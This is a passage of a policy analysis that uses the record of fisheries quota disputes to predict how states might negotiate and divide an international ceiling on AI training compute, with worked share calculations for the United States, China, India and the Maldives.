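Some draft treaties would reserve the largest training runs for an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty by Tolga Bilge under which only a joint laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Akash Wasil propose giving a "Multinational AGI Consortium" a monopoly on training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

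No state would have the right to train large models, so states would not have to divide it. They would still have to agree on where to put the laboratory and its chips, who works there, who pays, how votes are counted and who may use the results. Under Miotti's draft, members would cooperate in good faith so that the benefits of safe AI are "distributed globally", but the draft has no formula for distributing them.

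#### Changes to the threshold

Under most drafts, the limit is expected to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 10²² after four years to stop equally capable models. Miotti proposes that all members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it.

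A lower threshold would apply to everyone but affect states differently. A state that had already trained models just below the old limit would keep them, while one that was still preparing could no longer use that much compute. A developer that expected a cut would have reason to train early, just as a fishing fleet that expects quotas has reason to catch more before they are set.

### Quotas for making and buying chips

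Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to proposing national quotas. They would limit how many high-performance AI chips the world produces. Countries or blocs, such as the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would allocate production quotas to their manufacturers under an international agreement. The models for this proposal include OPEC, whose members coordinate how much oil they produce, and the American system for controlled drugs, in which officials set yearly production quotas based on expected legitimate use.

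This would create a common total and a dispute over how to share it, but the shares would go to countries that make chips. Most countries make none of these chips and would depend on a second set of limits. A multilateral council would classify buyers, and export authorities could cap how many chips each buyer could purchase. The limits would reflect "safety, geopolitical, and developmental considerations". As with the Atlantic tuna commission's criteria, nobody has assigned weights to these considerations, so a poor country could cite development while a supplier cited safety.

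The plan also leaves open whether a country could sell production quota it did not need. Neither Miotti's 2023 draft nor the draft by Scher and colleagues includes national compute quotas or permits that states could trade. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state that wanted more capacity would buy chips, which resembles buying a boat in a fishery with no national quotas.

No government proposed any of these drafts. Governments have used compute thresholds mainly to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act applies additional requirements to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The diffusion rule used the same threshold to control exports of the trained parameters of unpublished models. None of these measures prohibited a training run or set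 a total for states to share. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

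## What the fisheries record predicts for a shared compute ceiling

A sceptic could use the fisheries record to argue that a shared ceiling on compute would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. States that agree on a ceiling must divide it.
2. The states with the most compute will insist on shares based on past use.
3. Latecomers will refuse those shares.
4. Their refusal will block the ceiling, raise it, or leave so much compute outside it that it limits little.

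Nobody seems to have made this argument in print. Draft AI treaties take their precedents from arms control, OPEC and drug quotas. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) comes closest to a divided cap, but it is about energy use and about academics and small companies that cannot afford enough compute. The predictions below are therefore inferences from the fisheries cases rather than findings from AI research.

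### Must states divide a ceiling?

The treaty drafts are good evidence against the sceptic. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set a threshold for each training run, which applies to every state and doesn't divide compute into national shares. States could still argue over exemptions, licences and existing models, but they would not have to agree on percentages first.

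Uniform rules can lead to quotas later, as they did in the Northwest Atlantic. Members there began without national shares, but about twenty years after their first meeting they were dividing catch limits by country. A per-run threshold also lets total compute grow.

States would have a reason to limit total compute if they feared many AI systems running at once, and not only one very large model. They might also find chips easier to count than training runs. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, expect power shortages to push companies to spread single runs over several sites. To measure such a run, inspectors would have to add up the work done at each site, possibly in different countries.

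So states would not have to divide a ceiling under most of the existing drafts, contrary to the sceptic's claim. They would have to divide a ceiling on all the world's AI compute, and the following calculations assume a ceiling of that kind.

### Who has the compute

In October 2026 Epoch AI published estimates, based on customs records, of where AI chips have gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. Other estimates differ, partly because they count different things.

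| Estimate | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers by location, start of 2019 | about 70% | about 20% |
| AI supercomputers by location, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Chips delivered since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% |

The supercomputer figures come from Pilz and colleagues, whose dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and leave out chips smuggled into China. The European Union had about 5% in 2025, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025).

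Poorer states have very little compute. The World Bank reports that middle-income countries other than China and India have 48% of the world's people but 1% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest supercomputers. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) reports that India's public AI programme has more than 38,000 chips. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If each of India's chips equals an H100, the programme has about 0.2% of that total. India's true share is higher, because the programme does not include all private data centres.

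A record of training runs would be even more lopsided than a record of chips. Poleg finds, using Epoch AI's list of notable models, that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

### Four ways to divide a ceiling

Suppose states froze the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100s and divided it by one of four rules. The example covers the United States, China, India and the Maldives, a small island state.

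- **Current stock** gives each state the share it has now: 72% for the United States, 10% for China, 0.2% for India and, by assumption, nothing for the Maldives.
- **An earlier reference year** uses the start of 2019. India's public programme began only in 2024, so on the same basis India's share is zero.
- **Population** divides the ceiling among the world's 8.2 billion people.
- **A 10/20/70 mix** follows the ranges that the chair of the Indian Ocean talks reported: 10% in equal shares, 20% for development needs and 70% by current stock.

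The mix needs some further assumptions. All 193 members of the United Nations split the equal part. As in the Indian Ocean drafts, 40% of the development part goes in equal shares to small island and least developed states, of which there are about 75. The other 60% goes to developing countries by population, about 6.9 billion people including China. India's share is then:

(10% ÷ 193) + (12% × 1.45 ÷ 6.9) + (70% × 0.22%) = 2.7%

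| Rule | United States | China | India | Maldives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current stock | 72% (12.3 million) | 10% (1.7 million) | 0.2% (38,000) | 0 |
| Start of 2019 | 70% (12.0 million) | 20% (3.4 million) | 0 | 0 |
| Population | 4.3% (730,000) | 17.2% (2.9 million) | 17.7% (3.0 million) | 0.006% (1,000) |
| 10/20/70 mix | 50.5% (8.6 million) | 9.5% (1.6 million) | 2.7% (470,000) | 0.16% (27,000) |

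India's share would be largest if compute were divided by population, about six times its share under the mix. The Maldives' share would be largest under the mix, which would give it one H100 for every 18 people and India one for every 3,100. Large and small latecomers would therefore want different formulas, as they do in Indian Ocean fisheries.

China's share depends heavily on whether it counts as a developing country and which year is used to measure past use. If it did not count as a developing country, its share under the mix would fall to 7.1%, a loss of about 420,000 H100s. Pilz and colleagues put China at about 40% at the start of 2022, twice its share in 2019, but they are unsure whether the increase was real or came from gaps in their data. China would have reason to argue for using 2022, and the United States would have reason to dispute the figures.

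If each of the four states claimed the largest share in the table, their claims would add up to 110%, not counting any claims from the other 189 states. The mackerel states' claims added up to 152% with far fewer claimants.

### Would the largest holders insist on past use?

The United States would lose 30% of its compute under the mix and 94% under a division by population. American companies own most of that compute and would lobby against either rule. So the sceptic is probably right that the United States would reject any rule that ignored past use.

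But the United States might not accept a division based on past use either. Its 2025 chip rule set ceilings for other countries but not for the United States. A government that already controls access to most of the chips needs a formula less than a fishing state does, because it can decide who gets them without a treaty.

China, which holds the second-largest stock of compute, has no clear reason to favor dividing the ceiling by current stock. It would get 72% more compute if the ceiling were divided by population, and twice as much if it were divided by 2019 shares. The states with the most compute would therefore probably not form a single bloc. In the mackerel dispute, Norway likewise switched to the newcomer's argument.

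### Could latecomers refuse?

A latecomer can always refuse to sign, but its refusal matters only if it can then build or buy compute. Most latecomers to AI are closer to Somalia's position in the yellowfin dispute than to Iceland's in the mackerel dispute, because so few companies make the chips they would need.

China is the main alternative supplier, but it cannot yet replace Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Cheap electricity would not help most poor countries much either. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing compute differs between them by only 12–20%, because everyone pays world prices for the hardware. Buyers' doubts about regulation, finance or data protection can easily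 outweigh a saving of that size.

Concentrated supply weakens the sceptic's argument, though it doesn't fully protect the ceiling. The supplier states would have to keep refusing sales that their companies want to make, and the United States dropped its chip rule partly because it thought the rule would hurt American business. Smugglers also get around controls, and Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Even the lower figure exceeds the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025.

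The latecomers best able to refuse a shared ceiling are rich or large. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Gulf states using energy and capital to attract developers. Abecassis and colleagues argue that mid-sized economies could develop frontier models if they pooled their resources, and they mention five planned European sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each. They favor such a partnership because they think relying on American or Chinese systems would expose other states to service cuts, data theft and worse terms of trade. Those states would have a strong reason to object to a ceiling that fixed their shares at today's level, because it would make that dependence permanent.

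Some states with little compute, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, control a step in chipmaking that the largest holders depend on. They have leverage like that of the Pacific islands and could trade their cooperation for a larger share. A poor country with no place in the supply chain could not, even if it had a much stronger claim based on need.

### Could the United States and China begin alone?

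The United States and China together have about 82% of the compute delivered since 2022. If they limited themselves first, they would not need a formula for 193 states. Scher and colleagues propose such a start and expect nearly all other states to follow because of the two countries' influence. They suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure, and using sanctions where these incentives are not enough.

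The fisheries cases give some support to starting with a few states. Four governments ended the hunting of fur seals at sea in 1911, when few others were hunting there. But the four mackerel states that reached an agreement in 2025 claimed 79% of the total, about the same as the combined American and Chinese share of compute, and the states outside the agreement kept fishing.

The other 18% of the world's compute equals about 3.1 million H100s, enough for 15 systems the size of Colossus, though no single outsider owns all of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An American-Chinese agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Starting with two states could therefore give them time to negotiate with the rest, but it could not replace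 those negotiations for long.

The United States and China would also have to divide their part between them. If they divided it by current stock, the United States would get 88% and China 12%. China would be unlikely to accept a permanent seven-to-one disadvantage against its main rival, especially one that American export controls had helped to create. A per-run threshold would avoid this problem too, because it would set the same limit on the size of a training run for both countries.

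### Four predictions

The sceptic's last step, that refusal will damage the ceiling, fits most of the fisheries cases but not all. Coastal states won larger shares of South Atlantic swordfish without much change in the total, and European governments set totals too high even after they had settled their shares. A dispute over compute shares would therefore make a weak ceiling more likely, but other pressures could weaken the ceiling even without a dispute. The four predictions below cover how the damage would probably occur and under what conditions.

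#### States will build before the reference date

If shares depend on how many chips each state has on a future date, states will have a reason to install more before then. They could also announce data centres they have not yet built, as the Soviet Union did with whaling ships.

A large latecomer could change its record quickly. Epoch AI lists a one-gigawatt site that Reliance Industries plans in India for 2027, with roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is about 29 times the capacity of India's public programme and 6% of the present world total. India also offers data centres a 20-year tax holiday, and investors have committed more than 300 billion dollars there in a year, according to Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*.

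India and its investors have ordinary commercial reasons for these projects, and nobody is negotiating a quota. Such commercial reasons would make it hard to check the prediction that countries will build capacity to strengthen their claims. Companies and governments will spend almost a trillion dollars on data centres worldwide this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so a few billion spent for that purpose would be hard to detect. Idle chips would also be weak evidence, since Rhodium Group finds that India already uses little of its domestic capacity despite subsidised prices.

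The prediction holds only if installed chips count towards a share, the date for counting them has not yet passed, and suppliers keep selling. Negotiators could remove the incentive to install more chips by choosing a past date, as was recommended in the Pacific albacore talks. But that would base shares on a time when the United States had nearly three-quarters of the compute.

Two other treaties show the effects of different dates. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so a state could not gain that status by testing later. Nearly every other state eventually joined without weapons, in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament, but India rejected the division as discriminatory and tested a device in 1974. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that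 destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries with low consumption ten more years before they had to start cutting. In 1990 its members added a fund to help them pay for the change, and China and India then joined. A grace period suited these chemicals because they did gradual harm and had substitutes. It would suit compute less well if the aim were to prevent a dangerous model, because a state could train one during the grace period. A past cut-off date avoids that risk but gives latecomers nothing, so the states that propose one would probably have to offer something else, such as money or access to existing models.

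#### Host, owner and user will claim the same chips

In fisheries, the coastal state and the flag state can both claim the same catch. A data centre can have a third claimant, because the company that owns the chips often rents them to someone else.

Suppose a company from Arden, the distant-water state in the invented case, owns 100,000 chips in Corra and rents 60,000 of them to a developer from Brant. If the host state gets credit for the chips, Corra gets all 100,000. If the owner's state gets credit, Arden gets all 100,000. If the user's state gets credit, Brant gets 60,000 and Arden gets 40,000, assuming the company uses the rest itself. The user's state has a reasonable claim, since a ceiling on training is meant to limit what developers do with the chips.

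The amounts at stake are already large. China's share is about 10% by location but just over 5% by ownership, though part of the gap comes from differences in how Epoch AI made the two estimates. Epoch AI also leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The United Arab Emirates plans a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the local company G42 would build and operate with American partners. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the campus would have a capacity of 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, more than the world total used in the calculation above.

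India would face this dispute as a host. Rhodium Group expects India's new data centres to serve mainly foreign cloud companies, and thinks Chinese developers will want to rent any spare capacity. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the winning bidders in the public programme will probably look for customers abroad, so even that programme may serve foreigners. A host rule would credit India with a large record of use, though Indian developers might have done little of the training.

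A state may also want one rule for calculating past use and another for applying the quotas, because it benefits when more chips count toward its past use and when fewer count against its quota. American negotiators might claim the Abu Dhabi chips as American-owned when past use is calculated, then call them Emirati once the quotas apply. A treaty could prevent this by using the same rule for both, which would force each state to weigh the two effects against each other.

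An owner rule would also require someone to find the real owner. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, describes a company named Megaspeed that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Its ultimate owners may have ties to China. European companies similarly controlled purse seiners under the flags of Seychelles and Mauritius. Under any rule, China could get credit for smuggled chips only by admitting that it had them.

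This dispute is likely only if states divide a stock of chips among themselves. It would matter much less under a per-run threshold, since an oversized run would break the rule no matter who owned the data centre. The states involved would argue about who should have stopped it, but no quota would depend on the answer.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found a similar split in the wider industry. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the AI supply chain positions identified in the report, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Switzerland would gain from counting by headquarters and Vietnam from counting by territory. The report adds that neither kind of link shows that a government controls the activity, which is a problem for any treaty that makes governments responsible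 for quotas.

#### The ceiling will rise to fit the claims

Under the 10/20/70 mix, the United States would get 50.5% of the ceiling and would have to give up 3.7 million H100s. It could accept that share and keep all its compute if the ceiling rose 43%, from 17.1 million to 24.4 million. Latecomers would also get more, so every party would have a reason to agree. Indian Ocean states did something similar with their yellowfin total in 2026.

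Rapid growth makes raising the limit more tempting for compute than for fish. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the world would reach 24.4 million H100s in less than four months. Negotiators could present the higher ceiling as a short delay, whereas raising a catch limit by 43% would clearly depart from scientific advice.

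The ceiling is more likely to rise if states negotiate it together with their shares and express both in chips than if they first adopt a rule that sets it, as they did for South Pacific albacore. The albacore rule could be based on a long record of stock assessments. Nobody can yet calculate with similar confidence how much compute is safe, so governments that wanted a higher ceiling would find it easier to dispute the number.

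#### Temporary shares will last

States that could not agree on a formula might begin with temporary quotas based on the compute each already has. The Indian Ocean's interim tuna limits were also meant to be temporary, but they became an argument for permanent shares based on past catch.

Temporary compute shares would probably last if they continued by default and if states that benefited from them could block a change. An expiry date would weaken those states' advantage, but the ceiling would lapse if talks failed. Negotiators could instead write an automatic change into the first agreement, for example by moving one percentage point of the total each year from the portion allocated by current stock to the portion allocated by development needs. The United States would then have to win agreement from other states to stop the transfer.

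### Where compute differs from fish

#### History dates quickly

If a fishery's total catch stays about the same for ten years, each year counts for 10% of the ten-year average. If the world's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the latest year counts for about 70% of its ten-year average. Dividing a compute ceiling by a long reference period would therefore give almost the same shares as dividing it by current stock, and negotiators could not use the period to balance old users against new ones, as the Northwest Atlantic formula tried to do.

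A new entrant with money could also acquire a record fast. A state that bought a tenth of all the compute added in one year would end that year with about 7% of the world's stock. But its share could shrink just as fast. The planned Reliance site equals 6% of the present total and would equal only 0.6% of the total after two more years of growth at the same rate. Growth may already be slowing somewhat. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

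National shares have changed much less than the total. The United States had about 70% in 2019 and has 72% now. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will own around 15%, Europe 5% and other countries 11%, leaving the United States with about 69%. Old records soon become a poor guide to how much compute states have, but the United States could cite nearly any year and claim about the same percentage. The choice of year matters more to China and to latecomers.

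A growing total can make it easier to agree on shares, as it did for Atlantic bigeye. States could likewise let compute grow and give most of the increase to latecomers, but only if the ceiling were well above the amount that exists now. Under a ceiling meant to stop growth, latecomers could gain chips only if other states gave some up.

#### A fixed ceiling loosens

A limit on fishing days loosens as boats improve, and a limit on the number of AI chips loosens much faster as chips improve. Performance per chip in the largest AI supercomputers has grown 1.6-fold a year, according to Pilz and colleagues. At that rate, a fixed chip quota would allow about 6.5 times as much compute after four years. Negotiators can avoid this by counting operations or H100-equivalents instead.

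They cannot fix the effect of better algorithms that way. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as one estimate has it, the Maldives' 27,000 H100s under the mix could after two years do what about 245,000 can do now, which is more than Colossus had in March 2025. A share that looks harmless when states sign the agreement could therefore be enough to train a frontier model before the first review.

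The ceiling would then have to fall every year to keep its effect, and states would have to divide a cut each time. Cuts were the hardest thing for fisheries commissions to agree on. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, so that the ceiling would lose its effect more slowly. Governments would find restrictions on research harder to verify than limits on chips, because a new algorithm takes up no space and needs no special factory.

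#### One breach may be enough

Overfishing usually harms a stock gradually, so states that exceed the Atlantic yellowfin limit can still reduce their catches later and let the stock recover. If a compute ceiling is meant to prevent even one dangerous model from being trained, a single state could defeat it with a small share of the world's compute, and the others could not undo the result by using less compute the next year.

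A fisheries commission can therefore tolerate objectors that a compute agreement could not. The Indian Ocean's 2026 yellowfin measure took effect although states with 12.6% of the total stayed outside. The same share of compute would be more than two million H100s. This strengthens the sceptic's argument, because a few refusals could make the ceiling useless, and a state with enough chips could demand major concessions for joining.

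The same danger would give the leading states more reason to make that sacrifice, or to use force. No government would go to war over a mackerel quota, but Scher and colleagues propose that their coalition disrupt superintelligence development outside the agreement if necessary. Latecomers might then join out of fear, not because they thought the shares were fair. Fisheries offer little evidence on how long such an agreement would last, since commissions have mostly relied on trade measures and inspections.

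How much a single breach matters also depends on the purpose of the ceiling. If governments wanted only to slow the industry down, to save electricity or give regulators time, the harm from a breach would be roughly proportional to the excess compute, and the fisheries record would be a fairly close guide. The more a ceiling is meant to prevent one catastrophic event, the less its members could tolerate the partial compliance that most fisheries commissions accept.
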